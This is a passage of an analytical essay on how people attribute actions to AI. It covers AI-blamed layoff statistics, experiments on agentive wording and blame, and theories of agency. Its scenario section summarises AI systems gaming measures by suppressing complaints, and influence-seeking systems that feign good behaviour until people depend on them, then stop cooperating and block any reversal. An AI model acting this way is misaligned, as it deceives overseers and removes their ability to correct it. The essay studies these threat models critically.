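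Who could reverse the decision also changes over time. In the first month, the insurer's board could call the 40 people back. Three years later they have other jobs, the managers who could have trained replacements have retired, and the supplier knows the company can't easily leave. The board still has the legal power to reverse the decision, but doing so would be much harder.

Some of the work may have gone to other people. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* (Rani and Williams, 2026) describes workers who label images, rank a model's answers, or remotely assist "self-driving" vehicles. In International Labour Organization surveys conducted in 2022 and 2023, workers at outsourcing companies earned about $2.20 an hour for such data work in India and $1.10 in Kenya. If the insurer's supplier sends unclear claims to contractors in Nairobi, the insurer has partly replaced its staff with cheaper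 workers. The program may still do much of the work, so that one contractor is enough where ten claims handlers used to be needed.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers announce and records the reasons they give. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the totals for November 2026. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the same release on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, gives the AI figures for that month and for the year to date. Human Resources Director gives the figures up to July, and the row for August to October is calculated by subtraction.

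| Period in 2026 | All announced US cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers had blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in all of 2025, so the number has more than doubled. The monthly figures depend heavily on when a few large companies publish their plans, so the drop in August and the rise in November don't reflect changes in what AI systems could do.

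In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led the states with 15,790. This one plan may explain much of the jump, and many of the people it affects will presumably keep their jobs for years. CFi.CN says the company intends to make the reduction through automation, which could include factory robots as well as what readers usually think of as "AI".

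Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most on record for the industry. The previous record was 5,459, in November 2008, when insurers could attribute cuts to the financial crisis. Allstate plans to reduce its staff while it pursues AI projects to improve efficiency, according to CFi.CN.

Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that AI "was back in a big way". He added that consumer goods makers and insurers were now linking it to long-term plans for how they work. Employers attributed a third of November's cuts to market and economic conditions, slightly more than to AI.

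Human Resources Director points out that the count is not an independent measure of what drove each cut. Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's part, because citing AI makes an executive sound more forward-looking than admitting to having hired too many people. They also have reasons to play it down if they fear a strike or a hostile legislature.

Even an honest employer may have trouble giving one reason. If the insurer has lost customers, that explains why it wants to save money, and the program explains how it can manage without 40 people. Economists could estimate the cotton picker's share of the decline in hand picking because they knew what each method cost. Challenger's count doesn't include these costs, so it can't show how many of the 142,393 jobs employers would have cut anyway.

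Other evidence suggests that the overall effect on the labour market is still small. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, told the publication Human Resources Director that AI is not replacing workers en masse, at least in the labour data. The 142,393 announced cuts amount to fewer than one in a thousand American workers. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent that month. CFi.CN mentions studies that find no mass unemployment from AI so far, but more layoffs at large companies that adopted it and a greater effect on people early in their careers.

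The fall in total job cuts is weaker evidence. Employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts through November than in the same months of 2025, but more than half of that decline came from government, where cuts fell by 92 percent after the 2025 drive to shrink the federal workforce.

In November, American employers announced plans to cut 20,992 jobs and gave AI as the reason. Saying "AI eliminated 21,000 jobs" presents those plans as completed layoffs and the employers' explanation as fact. A company can make its explanation more believable by answering the same questions as the insurer. Procter & Gamble named a division, a range and a date. If it also named the tasks and the systems that will do them, outsiders could check in 2030 whether those systems were doing the work.

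### Who acts in three scenarios

An insurer can usually hire people again, even if doing so is expensive. Some AI researchers fear that societies will keep making similar decisions until nobody can reverse them. Three of their scenarios have been especially influential, and they differ in which subjects they give their verbs.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a scenario in two parts. The first starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A police department can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. If it uses powerful AI systems to lower that count, they may discourage people from reporting crimes because that is the easiest way to do it. Officials notice and choose a better measure, and the cycle repeats until the systems are too complicated for anyone to correct. Companies, investors and legislators have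 the same problem, and society gradually stops moving in the direction people want.

In the second part, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well at first, because good behaviour earns high scores and more responsibility. Once people depend on them too heavily to recover from a widespread failure, the systems stop cooperating.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that begins with software that helps managers run companies. The managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade increasingly with one another, in mining, construction, manufacturing and power, until they form a "production web" that needs no human workers. People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so few complain.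 Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and other things that humans need and machines don't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems can't run without people. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work, these institutions lose a reason to look after people, much as governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens. The losses reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising.

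| Scenario | People and institutions | Competition | AI or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, part I | "Corporations will deliver value"; "Law enforcement will drive down complaints" | States that slow down "will rapidly fall behind" | "machine learning will widen the gap" |
| Christiano, part II | "military leaders might issue an order" | Influence-seeking systems compete for influence | "influence-seekers can outthink an immune system" |
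| Critch | "managers are able to automate their jobs" | "competitive pressure for all companies to use it" | Software tools "sweep through companies" |
| Kulveit and colleagues | "Decision-makers at all levels will soon face pressures" | Firms and states lose ground if they hold back | "AI has begun to displace humans" |

All three name people and institutions far more often than the phrase "AI takes over" suggests. Kulveit and colleagues even conclude that the process needs no deliberate action by AI systems, only "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". Their use of "AI" as a subject is therefore mostly shorthand. "Once AI has begun to displace humans" can become "once employers have begun to use AI systems in place of people" without changing the argument.

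Christiano's use of "we" in his first part, as in "we will try to harness this power", raises Winner's objection that mankind has no procedure for trying anything. At one important point, he names no actor at all. After the sentence about corporations delivering value, he writes that "this mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". Executives might order the extortion, or AI systems might discover that it raises profits while the executives suspect nothing. A prosecutor could deal with the executives, but to stop the systems, engineers would have to change how they train them. Christiano seems to mean mainly the systems, since his concern is what happens when people optimise a poor measure, but the sentence fits either reading.

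Critch writes that software tools "sweep through companies", the same construction as the machine that "swept through the industry". He mentions the buyers in the next sentence, where he says that companies that automate too little fall behind.

Other writers sometimes leave these actors out when they summarise. In a short version of Christiano's story, Sam Clarke writes that AI systems "are deployed increasingly widely across society", without saying who deploys them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a gradual disempowerment scenario into a flowchart for risk managers, with an event called "AI displaces human labour". The chart runs from what AI can do to its widespread use and then to people who can't afford necessities. A risk manager who has only this chart would not know that employers chose to replace people, and might miss the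 chance to influence that choice. The paper itself expects much of the risk management to happen downstream, through managing how AI enters society and meeting people's needs.

### The objection that nobody fights back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios have a deeper fault than careless grammar. The paper examines work by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who imagines smaller harms from AI accumulating until society collapses. It doesn't discuss Christiano's or Critch's stories.

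Jedlička argues that both accounts are technologically deterministic, because in them AI advances and people only receive the consequences. Both also contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same. For example, automation makes companies richer, and they use the money to win permission for more automation. A realistic scenario would include feedback that counteracts change, such as layoffs that anger voters, who then elect a government that restricts automation. Jedlička's third complaint is that conflict and collective action are almost absent, which leaves people as onlookers.

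Workers have often acted to stop or limit new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to obtain rules on AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance in future because many of the workers now facing replacement are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. A bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, could face an opposing movement of people who have lost work or independence to it.

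Resistance might even come before the machines that people fear. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If enough people expect AI to take control, they may restrict it first, which would make their prediction false. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", as distinct from the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world. Results may also differ between the United States, the European Union and China, which have different laws and institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be "global and permanent".

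Critics too easily call accounts of AI "deterministic." *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one manifesto each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress and people who study AI's present harms. It concludes that all three camps present the future of AI as predetermined. But it also reports that the manifesto on extinction asks for an "off switch" and international limits, and that the one on present harms treats AI as something people can reshape or refuse. Such demands count against the label, as they do in Bernie Sanders's lecture on jobs.

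Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that people can still intervene. They suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing revenue from AI and restricting what AI systems may own. Jedlička partly anticipates this reply and explains in a note that "determinism" here also refers to a way of building scenarios that gives too much weight to technical momentum. The word fits better in that sense, but the criticism is then about emphasis.

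The claim about feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues consider several checks on the process and argue that they would fail or make things worse. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, the income would protect people from poverty, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them for taxes. A critic has to show what is wrong with this argument about balancing feedback, and might start with Norway, which has earned enormous sums from oil for decades and remains a democracy. Norway was already a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that a country's initial institutions make a large difference.

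Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say very little about conflict. They mention strikes, boycotts and revolutions, but deal with revolt mainly by suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and prevent it. That might be true of a state that already has AI forces, but it doesn't explain why soldiers, police officers and voters would let a government build them.

The same objection is weaker against the other two scenarios, which do include opposition. Christiano expects "populist pushes for reform" and expects some governments to slow down. In one version of Critch's story, citizens ask officials to shut the production web down, but governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In both scenarios, the opponents lose within a sentence or two of being mentioned.

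### Whether resistance would change the outcome

Defenders of the scenarios could reply that people can fight back and still lose. When workers broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, Parliament made the offence punishable by death and the government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and mechanisation continued. Jedlička admits that such revolts often had only brief direct effects and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. The paper also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. Its argument widens the range of possible futures, but it doesn't show that most of them are better.

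The timing of resistance probably matters more than its strength. Screenwriters could strike in 2023 because the studios still needed scripts. Workers have the most power over an employer before it can replace them, but that is also when they have suffered least, so people who wait until they are worse off may act too late. Christiano expects that people "really will be getting richer for a while", and in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion.

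Jedlička's idea about expectations is the best answer to this. People can act before the harm happens if they expect it, and the temporary halts to data centre construction show that some governments already do. Jedlička also notes that whom the public blames for a layoff may matter more than whether AI caused it. By that reasoning, employers who exaggerate AI's part in their job cuts could help bring about restrictions on AI.

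Kulveit and colleagues' own reply is that competition leaves each decision-maker little room. They write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is Dafoe's argument about selection by competition, and they cite the 2015 article in which he made it. Jedlička cites the same article for the meaning of technological determinism.

A national law can relieve this pressure, as the ten-hour limit did for textile mills. Kulveit and colleagues concede that such rules might gain time, but they expect companies to look for ways around them, and they think countries that give up the profits of AI may have to deal with stronger countries that didn't. Their remedy therefore requires international agreements, which are difficult to reach but have precedents.

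The argument from competition also assumes that supervising AI systems is a disadvantage, which depends on how well they work without supervision. An insurer that sacks its supervisors saves their salaries, but if its program sends letters that break privacy law, a more careful competitor may win its customers. Firms will face intense pressure to remove people only where doing so saves money after the cost of mistakes.

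### When the missing people change the forecast

Critch offers a way to decide when a sentence needs names. He calls his processes "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that they tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going, and it hardly matters who walks in front, so "They're going to the restaurant" doesn't need names. But if only one of them knows the address, whether the group gets there depends on her, and a listener needs to know whether she is coming.

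We can test forecasts about AI in the same way, by imagining that one of the people or organisations behind the sentence decides differently. If the outcome stays the same, the short version is harmless. Otherwise, the writer should name whoever could change the outcome and explain why they won't.

"AI will take over routine insurance claims" is a reasonable way to put it, because if one insurer refused, others would still buy the software and the industry would barely change. "AI will take over the courts" is misleading. In many countries a single legislature or supreme court could forbid it, so the forecast is about what legislators and judges will do.

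Critch's scenario is more convincing for companies than for governments. He tells it once with managers automated first and once with engineers automated first, and both versions end the same way. This explains what he means by robustness but isn't evidence of it, since a writer can give any number of stories the same ending. Still, an industry has many companies, so it is plausible that one company's refusal to automate wouldn't change the outcome.

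There are few large governments, and a decision by one could matter a great deal. Critch writes that nobody can make a legal case against the companies because the law relies on the "consumer welfare standard", a test in American competition law that asks whether consumers are worse off. Congress could change that test. The companies in his scenario also destroy drinking water and farmland, which environmental laws protect no matter how cheap the goods are. In one version, he says that countries with strict rules loosen them or lose importance, which repeats the competition argument. He would need to show that this argument holds for a country as large as the United States or China, and that competition has this effect before the companies become too strong to shut down.

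Critch recognises that a forecast could attribute humanity's destruction either to many agents together or to the competitive pressure on them, and he compares these descriptions to chemistry and biology as accounts of the same body. The first suggests making each company and AI system care about human survival, and the second suggests reducing competition. He thinks both remedies are valuable. He also declines to call the process itself an agent, to avoid confusion, and he puts quotation marks around "care" when he writes that competition doesn't care which jobs companies automate first.

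The milder version of the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues survives the test fairly well. In that version, people may stay comfortable through investments or government payments, but they earn a shrinking share of income from work and have less influence over what the economy produces. Thousands of employers could cause this without coordinating, and stopping them all would take an unusual law.

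The harsher version depends much more on unnamed people. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems may "command a growing share of economic resources" and outbid humans for land and energy. A program can't ordinarily own land, so somebody must own it on the program's behalf. If shareholders do, the money belongs to people, though perhaps very few, and a government that wants to tax it can identify the owners. If programs come to own property themselves, legislators or judges must first allow it, or authorities must tolerate arrangements in which the human owner exists only on paper. Kulveit and colleagues see the problem, since they suggest limits on AI ownership, but they don't explain why legislatures would fail to adopt those limits.

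The same is true of their claim that an "AI-enhanced security apparatus" could make protest ineffective. If a president commands it, nearly everyone else has lost power to a person, and the remedy is to limit what a president may order such forces to do. If nobody effectively commands it, people have lost power to the machines, and limits on the president won't help. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both cases, but the phrase "AI-powered states" doesn't distinguish them.

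Christiano's first part is harder to judge because so much of it depends on officials and executives continuing to use bad measures. A police chief who learns that the system is suppressing complaints can switch it off. Christiano argues that the chief eventually won't find out, because the systems will be too complex and the figures will look good. He gives a reason why the chief wouldn't act, so he isn't simply leaving people out. His explanation would fail if other AI systems helped auditors find the suppressed complaints, so the forecast depends on whether governments pay for independent checks while they still understand what they are checking.

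He has also described how people could lose the power to reverse such decisions. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI systems. People would then have nobody else to do the work, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to take it back. The lack of replacement workers is the insurer's problem after three years, on a much larger scale, and employers and governments could lessen it by keeping enough trained people. The systems would block a reversal only if they resisted it.

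That possibility is the subject of Christiano's second part, where "AI" means the systems themselves rather than the people behind them. He asks how often training will produce systems that seek influence and answers, "I don't know." One reason for worry is that influence would be useful for many different goals. But developers change models gradually, and might produce well-behaved ones before any model was capable enough to benefit from pretending to behave well. Companies still train and install these systems, but some AI systems have already done things that nobody asked them to do. Replacing "influence-seeking systems" with "the companies that use them" would turn Christiano's prediction about AI systems into a claim that companies will seek influence, which they already do.

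## Whether the wording changes what people believe

Leo Marx thought that sentences with "technology" as their subject draw attention away from the people who make the decisions, but he didn't test this on readers. Several researchers have since run experiments on related questions, typically by giving two groups the same story in different words and comparing their answers.

### Accidents without AI

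The best-known evidence that grammar affects blame comes from outside AI. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) told 236 Stanford students about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. The agentive version made her the subject of the verbs ("she toppled the candle"), while the other did not ("the candle toppled"). Students who read the agentive version blamed her more (4.8 versus 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 versus $689). Another 179 students first learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to her, and the agentive wording still added $153 to what they made her pay.

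The effect persisted even when people saw video of the event. Fausey and Boroditsky asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. People who read that he "tore" her costume gave him 39 percent of the blame, while those who read that the costume "tore" gave him 30 percent. The blame shifted to chance, not to Jackson. This supports part of Marx's argument, because someone who attributes an outcome to chance has no reason to hold anyone accountable for it.

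*Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) confirmed the results for Mrs Smith with a large sample of English-speaking Americans. Among Croatian students who read the story in Croatian, it found a smaller effect on blame and none on the fine. Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* extended the Croatian work to other accidents. It found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on penalties in any. The effect seems to be real in English, but it may not hold for every language or every story.

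Beliefs also affect wording. In the records of London's main criminal court from 1674 to 1913, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 76 percent of cases with the phrase "broke it" and 70 percent of those with "it broke". They warn that people may have said "broke it" more often when the defendant was guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports that people who thought someone had caused damage on purpose were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs. Counts of humanlike wording in the news have the same problem, since a journalist who already believes a program made a choice will naturally write "the AI decided".

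### Stories about AI

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, a Paris art collective, and none of it to Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose published code the collective had apparently reused. For *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues wrote two versions of a similar story and gave them to about 320 people online. One version described the AI as an artist's tool, and the other as an artist that acted independently.

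People who read about an independent AI held the AI more responsible and the human artist less, but they also held the technologist who created its learning algorithm more responsible, so the wording moved responsibility from one person to another. If the insurance company's customers reacted the same way, calling its program an agent would shift some blame from the manager who set the deadline to the developer who trained the model. That would be unfair to somebody, but customers would still hold people responsible, whereas Marx feared that people would be overlooked.

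Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differed in what the AI did as well as in how they described it, so readers may have been responding sensibly to different facts. Such differences can change whom people blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 135 people who read a story in which an AI had little agency blamed the human more than the AI. A similar number who read a story in which the AI had more agency blamed the AI more. To test wording alone, a researcher has to keep the AI's behaviour the same.

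Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tried to measure the effect of wording with 122 students. In their scenario, a chatbot called "Dr. A.I." gives dangerous health advice, and several people end up in hospital. In one version the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. They conclude that the first, agentive version led people to hold the company less responsible.

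The averages don't show this. On a 100-point scale, the company scored 72 in the agentive version and 69 in the other, and the AI scored about 50 in both. Petersen and Almor consider averages uninformative here because many ratings bunched at 0, 50 or 100, and base their conclusion on a statistical model that includes each student's experience with AI. They report that the agentive wording helped the company with all readers, and most with those with more AI experience. But the model's coefficients for wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which in a standard model means that the effect of wording shrinks or reverses as experience grows. The study is therefore weak evidence that agentive wording protects companies.

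### The largest test

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a much larger experiment. Between January and May 2026 they collected responses from 900 people in the United States, trying to recruit people without a background in computer science, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

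Most participants read about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that pick films on Netflix and products on Amazon. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. The anthropomorphic version made the AI the subject of verbs that normally describe people. The plain version used other verbs or described people using the AI. For example, the anthropomorphic articles say that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the plain ones say that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, so the researchers could check whether any text changes opinions in one sitting.

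To measure views on responsibility, Hou and colleagues described harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). These are the average ranks before and after reading:

| Articles | User | Developer or deployer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
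| Language models, anthropomorphic | 1.77 → 1.72 | 2.06 → 2.09 | 2.17 → 2.19 |
| Language models, plain | 1.85 → 1.75 | 1.97 → 2.01 | 2.18 → 2.25 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 1.72 → 1.66 | 2.01 → 2.06 | 2.27 → 2.28 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 1.82 → 1.84 | 1.96 → 1.97 | 2.22 → 2.19 |
| Warnings about AI | 1.80 → 1.82 | 1.96 → 2.01 | 2.24 → 2.17 |

Every group held the user most responsible and the AI least, before and after reading. No average moved by more than about a tenth of a rank.

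An ordinary significance test can't provide evidence that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the developer's rank, the Bayes factor was 6.36 in favour of no effect, meaning that the answers were 6.36 times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes a difference of roughly the size the researchers had in mind. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 86 percent confident that the wording makes no difference (6.36 / 7.36 = 0.86).

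The corresponding factor was 7.14 for fears of losing control of AI and 9.17 for a combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers. Across both technologies, 12 of the 13 measures passed the researchers' threshold of 3 for moderate evidence of no effect. The result for the other measure, a question about whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

These factors depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. The researchers treated an eighth of the answer scale, or a quarter of a rank, as a small but meaningful effect. On that assumption, 17 of the 26 comparisons for individual technologies pass the threshold. If the expected effect is half as large, only 5 do. The experiment is fairly good evidence against a moderate effect of wording, but little evidence for or against a very small one.

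The warnings did change some opinions. People who read them rated AI's impact on society 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale (Bayes factor in favour of a change over 147,000), while the other four groups' ratings rose slightly. Those who read the warnings also lost confidence in safety testing. Their fears of losing control are harder to interpret because the researchers asked different questions before and after. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points after the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points after the other articles, which suggests that the warnings did make people more worried.

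But the warnings did not clearly change anyone's place in the responsibility rankings, and for users and developers the Bayes factors favoured no change. This lack of an effect is less informative than it seems, because the experiment does not show that a single sitting can change whom people hold responsible, even though it was enough to change their opinion of AI.

### A near test of Marx's claim

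The articles on recommendation systems come close to a direct test of Marx's claim. In the anthropomorphic version, these systems "power your everyday experiences on the Internet". In the plain version, they are algorithms that "companies use to make predictions", which restores the missing actor. If this made readers hold companies more responsible, the developer or deployer should have moved towards first place. Instead, its average rank moved slightly away from first, from 1.96 to 1.97. It moved a little more after the anthropomorphic version, from 2.01 to 2.06. Marx would have predicted a difference in this direction, but it is tiny, and the Bayes factor was 3.63 in favour of no effect.

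The test is incomplete because the anthropomorphic articles also name Amazon, Google and Netflix and explain how such companies make money from recommendations. Readers of both versions could see who was behind the systems, whereas Marx objected to texts that leave those people out.

Two earlier experiments also found little effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of invented products, such as two tutoring apps, one described in anthropomorphic language and the other in plain language. When asked which they would trust for their own use, people chose the anthropomorphic description 51 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from half. The direction of the preference varied by product, and many people explained their choice by what was at stake. One participant would trust AI to transport goods sooner than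 passengers. The critic Emily Bender co-wrote the paper, so the result is unlikely to reflect wishful thinking.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them to judge situations involving AI in cars. On a five-point scale, the "trustworthy" group rated the AI's blameworthiness at 3.50 on average, and the "reliable" group rated it at 3.52. The "trustworthy" group agreed more that such AI cares about people's well-being. But their guidelines had said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so the difference may come from that description and not from the label.

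### Why the results differ

Fausey and Boroditsky varied the description of the accident that people then judged, whereas Hou and colleagues varied general articles about AI and then gave everyone the same accounts of harm, in all of which somebody "uses" an AI system. Hou and colleagues were testing whether a way of talking about AI carries over to a new case. Critics of public language often assume that it does, but this effect is probably harder to produce than a change in how people judge the event being described. Reading "the AI rejected her claim" in a news report could still affect how people judge that rejection.

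The questionnaires may also have undone the effect Marx described. He was concerned with what people notice, and asking people to rank the developer reminds them that there is one. A better test would ask "Who should answer for this?" and count how many people mention a company without being prompted. Fausey and Boroditsky cite their own earlier finding that people are more likely to remember who caused an event after agentive language, which is closer to Marx's point about attention. The ranking by Hou and colleagues also combines developers with deployers. A restaurant that runs a chatbot could count as either the user or the deployer, so the ranking can't show whether blame moved between the restaurant and the chatbot's maker.

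Years of exposure to this kind of wording might change beliefs in a way that one reading can't. Nearly 89 percent of Hou and colleagues' participants had already used chatbots, and most had probably seen many headlines about what AI "thinks". If such language had shaped their views, it would have done so in both groups before the experiment began, and a few plain articles might not undo it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that descriptions of AI influence the roles that people allow it to have in society. Testing for a slow effect would mean following readers for months or years. Until someone does, critics can reasonably suspect one, but they shouldn't assume that a single article misleads its readers.

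None of these experiments studied journalists or lawmakers, whose wording could matter more because other people depend on what they find out. A journalist who is satisfied with "the AI rejected the claims" may never ask which manager approved the rules, and then even a careful reader can't learn who it was.

Courts and tribunals have considered both whether wording is prejudicial and who is responsible for what a machine writes. In 2008 opponents of the title of a California ballot measure, "Eliminates right of same-sex couples to marry", challenged it in court, and the judge found "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs". Yet a few transitive verbs led to Mrs Smith having to pay $247 more. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong information its website's chatbot had given a passenger. In 2024 the tribunal ruled that the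 airline was responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote.

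## What would make it literally true that an AI acts

An airline can be responsible for what its chatbot writes whether or not the chatbot acted. Whether a program acts depends on what acting requires, and philosophers, computer scientists and sociologists disagree about that. Their answers lead to different verdicts on whether the insurance company's program acted when it wrote to claimants' doctors after a manager had told it only to clear a backlog by Friday.

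### Prediction and adaptation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this the "intentional stance", and his standard example was a chess computer. Nobody can work out its next move from the currents in its chips, but an opponent can often guess it by assuming that the computer wants to win. On this account, the claims program acts in the narrow sense, whether or not it is conscious, if we can predict its letters better by describing it as trying to clear the backlog than by describing it in other ways.

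However, a goal can fit a thing's behaviour by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. "The rock wants to stop the water" correctly predicts a dry pipe. Dennett could answer that physics predicts it just as well, but Kenton and colleagues instead require that an agent would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become thriftier, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

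Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. It moves the way it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. There is a 90 percent chance that the cheese is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. Choosing right therefore gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it a 30 percent chance. If the experimenters then start putting the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse time to learn this, a mouse that was going right to get the cheese will start choosing left.

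A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems that learn by trial and error similarly. The training process adapts to its environment, but the finished system usually doesn't, because its weights no longer change. Leo Marx's advice to look for the people behind the machine is sound for machines like these, because those people are part of what adapts.

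Language models are harder to classify. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that people can teach them things in the prompt, the text a model receives when it runs, without changing the weights. Suppose the manager tells the claims program that doctors now take a month to answer letters. If the program starts telephoning hospitals instead, it has adapted to a change in what its letters achieve. If it keeps writing letters, it may only be repeating a routine from its training data.

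Passing once proves little, since a programmer could have written the rule "if doctors are slow, telephone". MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They consider how fast and how well a system adapts, how many kinds of change it can handle, and how many goals people can give it. A person can adapt to far more changes than a thermostat, and a language model falls somewhere in between.

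### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, rather than something that belongs to an individual. They adopt the term "social licensing" from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues, who study how people come to treat an AI system as an agent that can answer for its actions. In one of Anicker's experiments, some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. Some languages mark such judgements in their grammar by putting a special ending on "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" but not in "the boy fell", which gives linguists clues about whom speakers treat as an agent.

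On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems are becoming more agentic. Timaite and Castelle quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They share the worry that companies may call their products agents to escape blame. They are also dissatisfied with Latour's broad definition of an actor, because it neglects power and accountability.

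Their account works well for accountability, because whether a child, a club or a company can answer for something depends on rules that people make. It works less well for the letters. If the insurer's staff stopped regarding the program as an agent, it would lose that status but keep writing to doctors, and somebody would still have to explain why.

The account also makes it hard to say what companies get wrong when they call their products agents. If agency is only a status that people grant, a company can make its claim true by persuading everybody. Timaite and Castelle can still object that people should refuse to grant the status, because anyone harmed by the product might have nobody to blame. That is a good reason to refuse, but it isn't evidence about how the program works.

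### Tools, markets and agents

Harari calls AI an agent because he thinks it can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself. Margaryan calls it a tool and also rejects the popular description of AI as a "collaborator", arguing that collaboration needs partners of similar status. But a thing can be both a tool and an agent, because "tool" describes what somebody uses it for and "agent" describes how it works. A shepherd uses a dog to move sheep, and the dog picks its own way around the flock. If the claims program did pick a step for itself, that is compatible with Margaryan's demand that people stay in control, and makes the demand more urgent.

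In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), the computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton require less for agency than Margaryan does. They define it as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and accept that AI systems can exercise some degree of it. Any program that can send email might qualify, but only if sending email counts as acting, which is the point in dispute.

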